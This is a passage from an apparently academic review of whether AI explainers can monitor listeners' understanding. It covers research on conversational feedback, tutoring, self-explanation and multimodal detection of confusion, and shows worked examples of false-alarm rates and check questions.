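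Schober and Clark (1989), in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers*, tested whether people understand a conversation better when they take part in it than when they only overhear it. A director described a set of odd figures so that a partner could put them in order. A third person listened and attempted the same task but could not speak. The partners did better than the overhearers. Since both heard the same descriptions, the content alone cannot explain the difference.

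In one transcript from this work, the director struggles to describe a figure that looks like a dancer, the partner suggests "a big fat leg", and the director uses that description from then on. The partner had helped to choose words that made sense to her, while overhearers had to manage with words chosen to suit someone else. She could also ask about anything that confused her, which overhearers couldn't do. The experiment doesn't separate these advantages, so it is stronger evidence for the benefits of conversation in general than for those of monitoring a listener's understanding.

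*Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* describes an experiment in which Fox Tree had people identify abstract shapes from recordings. They understood more when they overheard two people talking than when they overheard a monologue, and a follow-up study traced the advantage to hearing more than one perspective on each shape. An employment service could apply this with little effort by writing its standard explanation as a dialogue between an adviser and a client who asks the usual questions.

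In *Listener Responsiveness and the Coordination of Conversation*, Kraut, Lewis and Swezey (1982) had people listen to a speaker summarise a film, which is closer to following an argument than arranging figures is. Some listeners could respond freely, some could say only single words, and some could not be heard. Those who could respond freely did best when they later retold the plot and answered questions about it. But the speakers always believed that the listener could respond, so they may have misread an enforced silence as perfect understanding or as none. The researchers had also urged the listeners to be as responsive as possible, which could have improved their concentration. The result is evidence that feedback improves understanding, but these features of the design probably exaggerate its effect.

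### What a nod is worth

Listeners in these experiments could say something useful, but Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2000), in *Listeners as Co-Narrators*, studied people whose only task was to listen while a stranger described a narrow escape from danger. They distinguished two kinds of reaction, both of which are usually backchannels. Generic responses, such as a nod or "mhm", would suit almost any story, while specific responses, such as a wince or a look of fear, fit only what the narrator has just said.

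The first experiment had 39 pairs. Some listeners just listened, some prepared to summarise or retell the story, and some had to work out how many days remained until Christmas. In the first minute, the attentive listeners gave about 13 generic and four specific responses on average, while those who were counting gave six generic responses and hardly any specific ones. Raters who did not know the conditions scored the stories told to attentive listeners at 3.1 out of 5, against 2.2 for the rest. However, the narrators had heard the counting instructions and may have seen little point in telling the story well.

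In the second experiment, with 24 pairs, the narrators did not know what the listener was doing. Half the listeners pressed a hidden button whenever they heard a word beginning with "t", so they had to attend to every word but could not easily follow the story. Their specific responses fell from 2.2 a minute to less than one every ten minutes, while their generic responses fell only to about 80% of the normal rate. Their narrators again did worse. The endings of their stories averaged 2.25 faults out of a possible three, such as stopping abruptly or rambling on, compared with 0.4 for narrators with attentive listeners. One logger described a falling tree that clipped his foot as he ran from it. His listener gave a slight nod and a smile, and the logger went on to repeat himself, explain the obvious danger and half apologise for the story.

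Listeners who were not following the meaning still nodded at nearly the usual rate, so a system that counted nods would have rated most of them as good listeners. Specific responses would have distinguished them from attentive listeners, but these are much rarer, and the system would have to know which reaction suits which point. An explanation of how an algorithm compares clients also gives people less reason to react in specific ways, such as by wincing. Bavelas and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of treating a nod as a sign of inattention, since attentive listeners produce mostly generic responses.

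The experiments measured how well people told stories and did not test what the listeners understood. They also did not establish whether the missing reactions made the stories worse. A dull story draws fewer reactions, which may make it duller still, and Bavelas and colleagues concede that no available statistical method could separate the two effects. *Remembering conversation in group settings* cites other research which found that speakers say less to distracted listeners and change what they say. Some of this effect is specific to human speakers. A storyteller can lose heart when listeners don't react, but a program will deliver its explanation just as fluently, so designers cannot count on this part of the benefit of feedback.

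### Recordings and interviews

In laboratory tasks, researchers decide in advance who knows what and how the participants may communicate. To find out what happens without such rules, Fisher and colleagues recorded 11 consultations at a children's hospital in Bielefeld, in which eight doctors explained planned operations, mostly to parents. They divided each consultation into monological phases, in which one person spoke and the other gave at most backchannels (brief signals of listening), and dialogical phases, in which both took turns.

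Across the 11 consultations, monologue filled 73.5% of the time, ranging from 58% to 91%. Every consultation began with the doctor talking, but this opening was the longest phase in only three of them. After it, dialogue and monologue alternated. In one consultation, a doctor was describing how a child's broken bone would be set and fixed with wires. A parent asked permission to ask a question, then asked whether a colleague hadn't already tried this. The doctor confirmed it and explained why the earlier attempt had failed, which wasn't part of the planned explanation.

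Parents or children began 52 of the 78 dialogical phases, and doctors began 26, ten of them in a single consultation. Explainees in this hospital therefore started most of the two-way talk, which is closer to a question-driven system than to one that steps in unprompted. But the researchers coded only speech, so if a doctor asked a question because a parent looked worried, the data would include the question but not the parent's expression.

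The eleven recorded consultations show that people don't always finish explaining before they take questions, which is the order some designs for interactive XAI assume. The sample is too small to show how common any pattern is, particularly as all the recordings come from one hospital and the parents had to consent to surgery at the end. Fisher and colleagues treat alternation as a sign of co-construction, but they did not test what the parents had understood, so their data cannot show that more alternation leaves parents better informed. Lohmer's recordings of explanations of the board game Quarto have the same limit, so an explainer who went back over the pieces may have helped the listener or only delayed the game.

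In *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations*, Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues (2024) asked explainers what they thought their listeners knew, because recordings do not show this. Nine students learned the board game Quarto and explained it to someone they had not met, without the game on the table. The researchers interviewed each student before the meeting and again afterwards, when they also played back the video. They sorted the answers into Architecture, such as the pieces and rules, and Relevance, such as the strategy and what makes the game interesting.

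The explainers' assumptions about their listeners were vague at first but became strong beliefs as the explanation went on. They initially thought the listener mainly knew about Architecture and was mainly interested in Relevance, but later thought the listener knew about and was interested in both. Many ended the explanation even though they thought the listener still had gaps.

These interviews are the most direct evidence that human explainers have something like a partner model, but they do not establish that the models are accurate. Schaffer and colleagues studied the explainer's point of view, and explainers can hold strong beliefs about a listener that are wrong. Asking people beforehand what their listener knows may also make them think about it more than they usually would. It is easier to interpret why some explanations ended early. An explainer may decide that the listener knows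 enough to start playing and will learn the rest from the game, and grounding requires no more than that. A machine that kept explaining until no shortfall in understanding remained would continue longer than these explainers did.

### Tutoring

If human explanations work because explainers closely monitor the listener's understanding, that effect should be easiest to find in tutoring. Tutors explain for hours, they often have training, and researchers can test what their students learn.

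The term scaffolding comes from research on human tutoring. In *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving*, Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) observed a tutor helping 30 children aged three to five build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks. The tutor let each child do as much as possible alone. When a child needed help, she might simplify the task, point out a mismatch between two blocks, ease the child's frustration or demonstrate a step. Wood and colleagues argued that a good tutor needs both a theory of the task and a theory of how the particular learner performs. The second is close to what sXAI calls a partner model. Every child had the same tutor, so the study could not show that scaffolding works better than other ways of teaching.

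Wood, Wood and Middleton (1978) compared four ways of tutoring children in *An Experimental Evaluation of Four Face-to-Face Teaching Strategies*. With one group, the tutor gave more specific help after a failure and less specific help after a success. These children later did the task better alone than children who had received only demonstrations, only spoken instructions, or a mixture of the two that ignored how they were doing. The groups were small, but the result is evidence for adapting during an explanation. Adapting in this way requires the tutor to see only whether the child's last attempt succeeded, not why.

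Tutors perform badly when they have to say what a student believes. In *Can Tutors Monitor Students' Understanding Accurately?*, Chi, Siler and Jeong (2004) examined tutoring sessions about the human circulatory system and compared what the tutors thought their students understood with the students' own accounts. The tutors had some idea of how much of the correct account a student had grasped, but they were very poor at recognising the incorrect account the student held instead.

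This is a serious problem for the case for monitoring, which relies on catching false beliefs that people would not think to question, such as the job seeker's idea that her age explains the recommendation. Human tutors tend to miss such beliefs, even when they talk at length with one student about a subject they know. Experienced tutors may miss them too. Putnam (1987), in *Structuring and Adjusting Content for Students*, found that experienced teachers who tutored children in addition mostly followed a planned sequence of topics and seldom tried to find out the reasoning behind a child's mistake.

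Perhaps tutors rarely diagnose a learner's understanding because it is difficult, or because the information would not help them much. One way to find out is to give explainers the information and see whether they use it well. In *Information About a Layperson's Knowledge Supports Experts in Giving Effective and Efficient Online Advice to Laypersons* (Nückles, Wittwer and Renkl, 2005), computer experts in 80 pairs answered a layperson's questions in writing, and some of the experts could see an assessment of what that person knew. The explanations from those experts taught the laypeople more and left them with fewer follow-up questions. The benefit came from adjusting to the individual rather than from a general effort to write more simply.

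In *Is Underestimation Less Detrimental Than Overestimation?* (2008), the same researchers then showed experts a display that represented the layperson's knowledge correctly, exaggerated it or understated it. Laypeople learned less when the display was wrong in either direction. A bad partner model can therefore do harm, as in the invented example of the system that recorded a polite nod as understanding.

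In these two experiments, the researchers assessed the layperson's knowledge beforehand, so the experts did not infer it from her behaviour. This is personalisation in the terms used here. The results support asking the job seeker a few questions about her knowledge before the explanation begins. They also show how much accurate monitoring would help if a system could achieve it.

More detailed information about a learner's errors does not always help a teacher more. In *Studies of Diagnosis and Remediation with High School Algebra Students*, Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues (1989) compared two ways of dealing with errors in algebra. Some students received help aimed at their specific mistake, while others were retaught the correct procedure. Both groups improved, and neither did reliably better. Knowing roughly how much a person understands may be enough to avoid talking over her head, and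 identifying her exact error may then add little. However, the study covered only one school subject, with well-defined procedures. Teaching the correct account again might do less for someone who thinks the system is biased against her, since she has a reason to disbelieve it.

Forbes-Riley and Litman tested a spoken dialogue system that taught physics and monitored students during the lesson. After each answer, it used the student's tone of voice, choice of words and the course of the conversation to judge whether the student sounded uncertain. A student who answered correctly but hesitantly might have guessed, so the system gave further help where an ordinary tutoring program would have moved on. *Benefits and Challenges of Real-Time Uncertainty Detection and Adaptation in a Spoken Dialogue Computer Tutor* (2011) reports a controlled comparison with two versions that did not adapt this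 way.

Students with the adaptive version did better on average, but the difference was statistically significant only for some of them. The main problem was that the system missed much of the uncertainty, so students received less extra help than the design intended. When it correctly recognised uncertainty and responded, students improved on the point in question. This is encouraging for the second half of the sXAI proposal, that adapting helps once the system has detected a problem. The results also suggest that poor detection can remove most of the benefit. The system had much more information than a nod provides, because it always had the student's answer as well as the tone of voice.

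In *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems* (2011), VanLehn compared many systems, grouped by how finely they interact with the student. The coarsest respond only to final answers, others respond to each step the student writes down, and the finest discuss the reasoning within a step. The table gives each group's average advantage over learning the same material without a tutor, in standard deviations.

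| Type of tutor | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Computer, responding to final answers | 0.31 |
| Computer, responding to each step | 0.76 |
| Computer, discussing reasoning within steps | 0.40 |
| Human | 0.79 |

An advantage of 0.79 standard deviations would put the average tutored student ahead of about 79% of untutored students. Many researchers had expected human tutors to produce an advantage near 2.0, based on well-known experiments from the 1980s. VanLehn noted that the tutored students in those experiments also had to meet a higher standard before moving on, which would have raised their scores regardless of the tutor's skill.

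Students learn much more when a tutor responds to each step than when it responds only to the final answer, but there is no sign that finer-grained interaction adds more. The low figure for the finest-grained systems comes from a different, smaller set of experiments, and VanLehn did not conclude that finer interaction does harm. His explanation is that the benefit levels off once a tutor responds to each step. If so, an explainer needs to respond often enough to catch errors soon after they happen, but a human's sensitivity to looks and pauses adds little to learning.

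Later reviews broadly agree. In *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes* (2014), Ma, Adesope and colleagues analysed 107 comparisons and found no significant difference between intelligent tutoring systems and individual human tutors. In *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), Kulik and Fletcher reviewed 50 evaluations and found a median advantage of 0.66 standard deviations over conventional teaching. The advantage averaged 0.73 on tests the researchers had designed, but only 0.13 on standardised ones. Part of what these systems teach may therefore be specific to the exercises.

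Step-by-step tutoring is a successful form of monitoring that tracks the student's work. Similarly, in the Lego experiment, seeing the blocks saved time but seeing the face did not. The comparison with XAI is looser because a student solves dozens of problems and produces steps throughout, while the job seeker may spend five minutes with the recommendation and write nothing down. To get evidence of this quality, an explainer has to give her something to do.

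### Why tutors can misjudge students and still teach them

In the conversation experiments, communication suffers greatly when feedback is removed. Yet tutors who receive plenty of feedback form inaccurate pictures of their students and still teach them successfully. Both findings can be true if feedback helps mostly in ways that don't depend on an accurate model of the listener's mind.

A listener's feedback could help by correcting the explainer. In *Spatial Perspective-Taking in Conversation* (1993), Schober had people describe where objects were. Speakers with a partner who could respond took the partner's point of view less often than speakers talking to nobody in particular. They could do this because the partner would object if a description made no sense. On this account, an explainer can start from a crude guess about the listener and let her correct it, provided that she notices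 the problem and is willing to mention it.

Psychologists also disagree about how much people model each other in ordinary conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, hold that partners have to update their common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share, moment by moment. Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a Mechanistic Psychology of Dialogue*, think that much of this happens automatically. Each speaker tends to reuse the other's words and sentence patterns, which leads the two to think about the situation in similar ways. Pairs who describe positions in a maze, for example, soon settle on the same scheme, such as rows and columns, without discussing it. Speakers can also work out what the other person knows when they have time, but they don't have to. If Pickering and Garrod are right, people rely less on the kind of partner model at the centre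 of sXAI than its supporters assume. A machine might still benefit from such a model, but the evidence for that would have to come from studies of machines.

Students may also learn much of the material by explaining it to themselves. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues gave 13- and 14-year-olds a text about the circulatory system. Fourteen students had to explain each sentence to themselves after reading it, while ten read the whole text twice. Neither group received help adapted to the individual student. Scores rose by 32 percentage points among those who explained and by 22 among those who reread. In *Inducing Self-Explanation* (2018), Bisra, Liu and colleagues combined 69 such comparisons and found that students prompted to explain had an average advantage of 0.55 standard deviations.

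In *Learning from Human Tutoring*, Chi, Siler and colleagues (2001) told one group of tutors not to explain anything or say whether an answer was right, but only to encourage students with prompts such as asking them to say more. These students learned about as much as students whose tutors taught normally. A tutor who cannot tell what a student believes can still ask her to put it into words, and the student may then notice the gap in her own understanding.

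A machine can easily copy this. After explaining that it rates combinations of qualifications, the employment service's system could ask the job seeker to say in her own words why care work and bookkeeping might go together. Her answer would be substantive feedback, and far better evidence of her understanding than an "mhm". Putting the explanation into words might also help her, even if the system made no use of her answer. But this takes effort, and a person who only wants to enrol may not be willing to make it.

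Self-explanation is also riskier with an AI system than with a textbook. The students could check their ideas against the correct account of the heart in front of them, but the job seeker has only a recommendation and whatever the system has told her about it. She might reason that care homes must need people who can keep accounts, which is a sensible explanation of the pairing but may have nothing to do with how the algorithm arrived at it. The system would then have to compare her explanation with what the recommender actually does and correct her if they differ.

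## Can a machine tell whether someone has understood?

Human tutors often miss what a student has got wrong. A machine could in principle do better, because it can continuously record nods, glances and pauses. So far, systems can recognise fairly well when someone is stuck on a physical task. But when the person is only listening, systems that rely on the face or gaze do little better than guessing, and the best reported score comes mainly from the words of the conversation.

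### What a listener's signal conveys

Much of this research builds on a scheme that the linguists Allwood, Nivre and Ahlsén proposed in *On the Semantics and Pragmatics of Linguistic Feedback* (1992). They distinguish four things that feedback can convey:

1. Contact: the listener is willing and able to continue the interaction.
2. Perception: she can hear or see what the speaker is presenting.
3. Understanding: she grasps what it means.
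4. Attitude: she accepts or rejects it, or agrees or disagrees with it.

If her sound cuts out, the job seeker cannot understand the sentence she missed, and she will not hear anything if she has left the conversation. Evidence that she has understood is therefore also evidence of perception and contact. If she says "Pardon?", she is still in contact but has not heard the sentence, while if she asks "What do you mean by a combination?", she has heard it but not understood it. Her attitude is less reliable evidence of understanding. If she objects that bookkeeping would bore her, she has understood that the system recommends it, but people can also agree politely with something they haven't followed.

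An "mhm" reliably conveys only contact and, usually, perception. Conversation analysts call it a continuer, because the listener passes up a chance to speak and invites the other person to go on. In *A Multimodal Account of Listener Feedback in Face-to-Face Interactions*, Rossi, Schröer and colleagues also describe such sounds and nods as signals of attention and participation. When the system begins by telling the job seeker that it compared her with other clients, her "mhm" may mean that she is waiting to hear why this matters. She has also passed up a chance to ask a question, which is weak evidence that nothing is badly wrong.

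A dictionary of signals isn't enough to tell a system whether someone has understood, because people can vary their feedback in so many ways. In *Probabilistic Pragmatic Inference of Communicative Feedback Meaning*, Buschmeier and Kopp (2019) point out that speakers can modify and combine sounds such as "mm" in a rapidly growing number of ways, and vary them further with nonverbal markers. They therefore treat each signal as uncertain evidence. Buschmeier and Kopp (2011) described a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables in which evidence about one changes the probability of the others. Evidence of contact raises the estimated probability that the user can perceive what the system is telling her, which in turn raises the estimated probability that she understands. The system also uses its estimates from one moment to calculate those for the next. Buschmeier and Kopp (2012) added acceptance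 and agreement, and used the context of the dialogue to interpret each signal.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows what an "mhm" is worth in such a model. Suppose the system puts the chance that the job seeker has understood a point at 60%. Suppose also that people say "mhm" after 50% of the points they understand and 40% of the points they don't. (The ratio matches the 80% that Bavelas and colleagues found for distracted listeners.) After an "mhm", the chance that she has understood is

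0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.30 / 0.46 ≈ 0.65.

The signal has moved the estimate by five percentage points. Suppose she then restates the point correctly, which people do after 50% of the points they understand but only 5% of those they don't. The same calculation gives 0.30 / 0.32, or about 0.94. The arithmetic is easy, but it requires knowing how often people give each signal when they have and have not understood. Buschmeier and Kopp (2018), in *Communicative Listener Feedback in Human–Agent Interaction*, argue that artificial speakers need to attend and adapt to such feedback. How well they can do this depends on how often people give each signal in the two cases.

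### What else could cause the signal

The table sets out the signals that a system could use.

| Signal | What the system measures | What it may indicate | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backchannels | Words such as "mhm", with their timing, pitch and loudness | Attention, and sometimes understanding; a quieter voice may indicate trouble | Politeness, habit, wanting to finish |
| Gaze | Whether she looks at the explainer, the task or elsewhere, and how often this changes | Mental effort, difficulty, a wish for help | Curiosity, checking, planning, a change of topic |
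| Head movement | Nods, shakes and tilts | Understanding, or partial understanding if the nod is hesitant | "Go on", agreement, local custom |
| Facial expression | Movements such as a lowered brow or tightened eyelids | Confusion | Concentration, disagreement, bright light |
| Hesitation | Pauses, "um", slow answers | Uncertainty | Searching for a word, speaking a second language, tact |
| Typing | Delay before a reply, pauses between keys, deletions | Uncertainty | An interruption, a small keyboard, careful writing |

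The same gaze pattern, for example, may reflect confusion, verification, curiosity, familiarity or planning, as Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) note in *From Gaze to Guidance*. A job seeker who reads one line of her recommendation three times may be confused, or she may be copying down the name of a course.

Typing is the only one of the six signals that an ordinary chatbot could collect without a camera or microphone. In *Identifying Emotional States using Keystroke Dynamics* (2011), Epp, Lippold and Mandryk asked people to report how they felt while software recorded the timing of their keystrokes. Their models distinguished two levels of each of six states, including confidence and hesitance, with 77% to 88% accuracy. But a hesitant person may understand and still be unsure what to do, so these results don't show that typing reveals comprehension.

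A person's general state can also affect several signals at once. Paletschek (2024), in *A Paradigm to Investigate Social Signals of Understanding*, warns that stress changes how people express themselves, so a detector that does not account for it is unreliable. In Paletschek's experiment, people hear the rules of a game, with or without added stress, and mark when they felt they understood or were confused. The procedure did raise stress, so researchers can use it to measure how stress affects people's signals. This matters for an employment service, whose clients may well be anxious before the explanation starts.

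### How well recognition works

The most encouraging results come from physical tasks. *Uh, This One?* (Stiber, Bohus and Andrist, 2024) defined confusion as the moments when someone doing such a task is stuck and needs help, and compared gaze, head pose and hand movements in those moments with the rest of the task. Large neural networks trained on first-person video recognised confusion well. Simpler models that used the behavioural measures did about as well, even on tasks that were not in their training data. Being stuck on a physical task has visible effects, much as misplacing a block did in Clark and Krych's experiment, but someone listening to an explanation can stop understanding it without any change in what she is doing.

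Research on robots that give presentations comes closer to the job seeker's situation. In *Multimodal User Feedback During Adaptive Robot-Human Presentations*, Axelsson and Skantze (2022) recorded 28 people while a robot told them about a piece of art. Their models predicted well whether a listener's feedback was positive, negative or neutral. But observers had chosen these labels by watching the listeners, so the models learned to reproduce the observers' impressions.

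Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, had forty people each hold six conversations about recipes with a robot that sometimes interrupted, made irrelevant comments, or gave too much or too little information. After replying to each of the robot's utterances, the listeners themselves pressed a button to indicate whether it had been a mistake or inappropriate. This produced 2,600 short videos, 27% of which contained a mistake according to the user. The researchers trained a model to pick out moments of facial movement and classify them, but it barely beat chance when tested on people who were not in its training data.

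The model could recognise obviously confused faces in a separate set of short clips with exaggerated expressions. Human raters who watched the robot videos also found only about half of the mistakes. Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a problem without showing it to the robot. If so, a better camera or a larger model would not help much, since there may be nothing to see. The experiment is less informative about comprehension, because someone can recognise an irrelevant comment and still understand everything.

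The most detailed recordings of explanations are in MUNDEX, an annotated collection in which one person explains a board game to another in German. Türk, Wagner and colleagues introduced it in *MUNDEX* (2023), and Wagner reports in *The multimodal expression of (non-)understanding in dyadic explanations* that it contains 87 explanations. After each explanation, the participants watched their own recording and marked where the explainee had or had not understood.

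Türk, Lazarov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictability of understanding in explanatory interactions based on multimodal cues*, used MUNDEX to train a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The model could distinguish understanding from non-understanding using vocal sounds, facial expressions and movements of the head, hands and torso, and many kinds of signal contributed. The researchers caution against generalising because the data covered only 21 explainers and explainees, who differed a great deal from one another.

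In *Predicting States of Understanding in Explanatory Interactions Using Cognitive Load-Related Linguistic Cues*, Wang, Türk and colleagues (2026) attempted a harder task with four categories: understanding, partial understanding, non-understanding and misunderstanding. They used 642 moments that explainees had labelled themselves, taken from 21 explanations. A German language model received the words spoken around each moment, along with measures of how predictable the speech was, how complex its grammar was, and how much the explainee's gaze varied. The model reached a macro-F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.76 when it used the words alone. Macro-F1 balances misses against false alarms and averages the result over the categories. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would give about 0.25.

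A live system would probably do worse, for two reasons. The model received the utterance that followed each moment, in which the explainer might already be clearing up the problem. The same pair of speakers could also appear in both the training data and the test data. The model could therefore have learned how particular people talk, or which parts of a particular explanation caused trouble, which would not help it with a stranger.

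A stricter test with the same corpus gave a much lower score. In *Gaze as Evidence for Common Grounding*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) used 807 moments from 26 explanations and tested their models on explainers who were not in the training data. The task was to predict whether a moment was labelled as understood or not, using only where the two people looked. The models reached a macro-F1 of 0.564. A model given only whether the label came from the explainer or the explainee scored 0.544, so gaze added very little. On average, explainees looked at the explainer 29% of the time in moments labelled as understood and 38% in the others, but the two distributions overlap too much for a system to judge a single moment this way.

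The results also depend on how researchers summarise gaze. Li and colleagues found that the explainee's gaze varied less in moments of understanding, while Wang and colleagues found it tended to vary more. The two teams measured variation and grouped the labels differently, so their findings may not conflict. Still, a designer could not draw a simple rule such as "restless eyes mean confusion" from them.

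Facial expression did no better in a large study of students. *Boundary Conditions for AU-Based Detection of Understanding* (2026) studied 198 people who read Robert Frost's poem "The Road Not Taken" over a video call and answered eight questions about it. Software measured 17 facial movements, and the researchers tested their models on people outside the training data. The better model found 53% of the video segments labelled as confusion, but only 4% of the segments it flagged as confusion had that label. The task should have been easier because the researchers had used a lowered brow and tightened eyelids to find possible moments of confusion. An earlier study with riddles had separated the states well, but it used cleaned data and problems with definite solutions. The students reading the poem also worked silently and alone, so they had no one to signal to.

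### Multimodal language models

For this task, newer systems use general-purpose models that can process images and speech together with the conversation. This could help with ambiguity, since the model has a record of what the person was looking at and what had just been said. Danry and colleagues built an assistant that improved recall in a trial with 36 readers. Smart glasses record what the reader sees and where she looks, and every half second GPT-4.1 writes down the word or object in view. The model then uses this list to suggest where she may have had difficulty. The researchers did not trust these suggestions enough to act on them without checking, so they instructed the assistant to use cautious language and confirm the difficulty with the reader before explaining.

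*UUBench* (2026) tests how well such models respond to unspoken cues. It scores the model's reply, for example on whether an avatar answers about the thing a person is looking at, or treats a shake of the head as agreement. An avatar loses marks if it reads a slight hesitation as a pronounced one and adds an unnecessary check. This is a sensible standard for conversation, but a model could meet it by replying tactfully without knowing what the person had understood.

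There is also some evidence that these models are too optimistic. In *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026), Li, Gatt and Poesio examined pairs working from maps with different landmarks, and found that some vision-language models overestimate how much the two people have in common. An explainer with this bias would tend to carry on when it should stop. GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, and its successors may interpret video better. But they would still face the difficulty that people often give no sign of a problem, as Janssens and colleagues found.

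*Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations* (2024) examines whether language models can predict an explanation's success from the dialogue transcript alone. Such predictions could help an employment service review past conversations, but an explainer needs them during the conversation, while it can still change what it does next.

### Who decided that the person had understood?

A detector learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, so its score is hard to interpret unless you know where those labels came from. They may come from an observer, the listener or a test, and these sources often disagree. In MUNDEX, Li and colleagues found 135 pairs of labels in which the explainer and the explainee had judged roughly the same moment. In 44 of them, one thought the explainee had understood and the other didn't. Some of these conflicts may be due to timing, since the two labels were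 typically about four seconds apart.

People systematically overrate their own understanding, which weakens self-reports as a standard. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*. Participants rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, wrote out step by step how each one worked, and then rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and the drop was larger for devices than for facts or for procedures such as how to cook a dish, so the effect was not just general overconfidence. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people mistake being able to see a device's parts for knowing how they work together.

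The illusion also occurs with explanations of AI. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues gave people without technical training explanations that showed how much each factor had contributed to individual predictions, then had them work out how the model behaved in general. Participants' confidence in their understanding fell once the researchers examined that understanding, in a supervised study with 40 people and an online one with 107. Buschmeier and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can leave a false impression of understanding. A chart that looks complete may be especially likely to do so.

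This creates a serious problem for monitoring. People who wrongly believe they have understood are the ones who most need an adaptive explainer, but they have no reason to frown or hesitate and may nod with conviction. A detector trained on self-reports would also have learned to count these moments as understanding.

Having people watch a recording afterwards reduces the problem, because they may by then have discovered some of their mistakes. This is how explainees in MUNDEX could label moments as misunderstanding. They would have labelled any mistake they still held as understanding. Misunderstanding was the hardest of the four states for Wang and colleagues' model to predict. They suggest that one reason may be that people were unaware of their misunderstanding at the time, although it was also the state with the fewest examples.

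The study with Frost's poem combined each written answer with a rating of certainty, rather than relying on self-reports alone. It labelled people who were wrong but certain as having misunderstood, and people who were right but uncertain as underconfident. These labels are closer to what an explainer needs, but the models predicted them poorly.

### Differences between people

Even with perfect labels, a signal that indicates confusion in one person may mean nothing in another. Garnier, Le Ferrand and Ringeval (2023) had people follow a partner's directions on a map over a video link, and secretly scripted breakdowns in the connection. Listeners reacted with about fifty different verbal and nonverbal signals, but only twelve were used by more than half the listeners. On average, the students reading Frost tightened their eyelids slightly less when they had partly understood a question than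 when they were wrong and unsure, but a substantial minority did the opposite.

Some of this variation is cultural. In *Cultural Display Rules Drive Eye Gaze During Thinking* (2006), McCarthy, Lee and colleagues asked Canadian, Trinidadian and Japanese participants questions face to face. When people knew the answer, the Trinidadians kept the most eye contact and the Japanese the least. When they had to think, the Canadians and Trinidadians looked up, while the Japanese looked down. A system trained on Canadians could mistake a Japanese client's thinking for inattention. In *Backchannel Responses as Strategic Responses in Bilingual Speakers' Conversations* (2003), Heinz also found that Germans give fewer backchannels than Americans do, so a detector trained on MUNDEX might overrate an American's understanding.

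Autistic people may be at a particular disadvantage. *Gaze Aversion as a Cognitive Load Management Strategy in Autism Spectrum Disorder and Williams Syndrome* (Doherty-Sneddon, Riby and Whittle, 2012) found that autistic children questioned face to face looked away more as the questions got harder, as other children do. But they also looked away unusually often while listening, which is when an explainer would be monitoring them. Wehrle, Vogeley and Grice (2023) found that autistic adults talking to each other used fewer and less varied backchannels. Neither difference implies poorer understanding. An explainer that treated averted eyes and silence as signs of confusion would keep repeating explanations that these listeners had already understood.

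A system could try to learn each person's habits first, and compare her with her own past behavior instead of an average. For that it needs examples of how she looks when she has and has not understood, which it can get only by testing her. This might be feasible for a tutor she uses every week, but the job seeker's conversation may be over before the system has enough examples.

### False alarms, misses and check questions

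Non-understanding is usually less common in a conversation than in a research corpus, and this makes alarms less reliable. As an illustration, take a detector that is much better than most of those described here. It recognises 80% of the moments when someone has not understood (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 80% of the moments when she has (its specificity). Suppose that 15% of moments are non-understanding. Over 1,000 moments, the results would be:

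| | Not understood | Understood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 120 | 170 | 290 |
| No alarm | 30 | 680 | 710 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Only 120 of the 290 alarms (about 41%) are correct. The detector makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, but most alarms come from moments of understanding because there are so many more of them. Of the MUNDEX moments that Li and colleagues used, 55% had a label other than "understood", because participants had marked selected points in the conversation. About 83% of the same detector's alarms would be correct there. A developer who tested it on that corpus could therefore overestimate how often its alarms would be correct in actual use.

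Whether 41% is good enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false alarm wastes the job seeker's time, may interrupt her thinking, and can come across as condescending. It might also make her doubt something she had understood. After a miss, she may turn down a suitable course or enrol on the wrong one. If the extra help always works, responding to an alarm is worthwhile whenever a miss does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a false alarm (170 divided by 120). Giving the same help when there is no alarm is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 23 times as much harm (680 divided by 30).

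Instead of explaining again, the system can ask a check question, which takes less effort. In the illustration, asking after every alarm would mean 290 questions and would reach 120 of the 150 problems, while asking the same number at random moments would reach about 44. A detector that is wrong in most of its alarms can therefore still be useful for deciding when to ask, provided that it achieves 80% on both measures. The gaze and face models described above fall far short of that.

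The question has to test what the person knows. Asking "Did you understand?" prompts another claim about understanding, and someone with a false belief will sincerely say yes. It would be better to ask the job seeker whether the system would still have recommended the care course if she already had a bookkeeping certificate. Her answer might also show what she has misunderstood, which an alarm cannot do.

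Asking works better when a later point depends on the current one, when a mistake would have serious consequences, or when the system doesn't know the person well enough to interpret her behaviour. It is less suitable for minor details, or when someone is busy with her hands and visibly making progress. Janssens and colleagues also recommend that designers elicit feedback where they need it, since people often don't volunteer it. Stange and Kopp, in *Towards Robots That Meet Users’ Need for Explanation*, report that users of a self-explaining robot hesitated to request explanations even though the researchers had specifically told them to. People who need a question box may therefore not use it.

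Stange and Kopp's work also suggests that a system could anticipate the need for an explanation without monitoring the person. They showed 97 people videos of a robot doing surprising things and then explaining itself. The explanations were particularly helpful for behaviour that people had found undesirable. A system can often predict when its output will be surprising or unwelcome. The employment service's algorithm, for instance, can calculate that few clients receive a combination of care work and bookkeeping, and it could offer the job seeker a reason before she reacts.

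## How an adaptive explainer works, and what simulated listeners show

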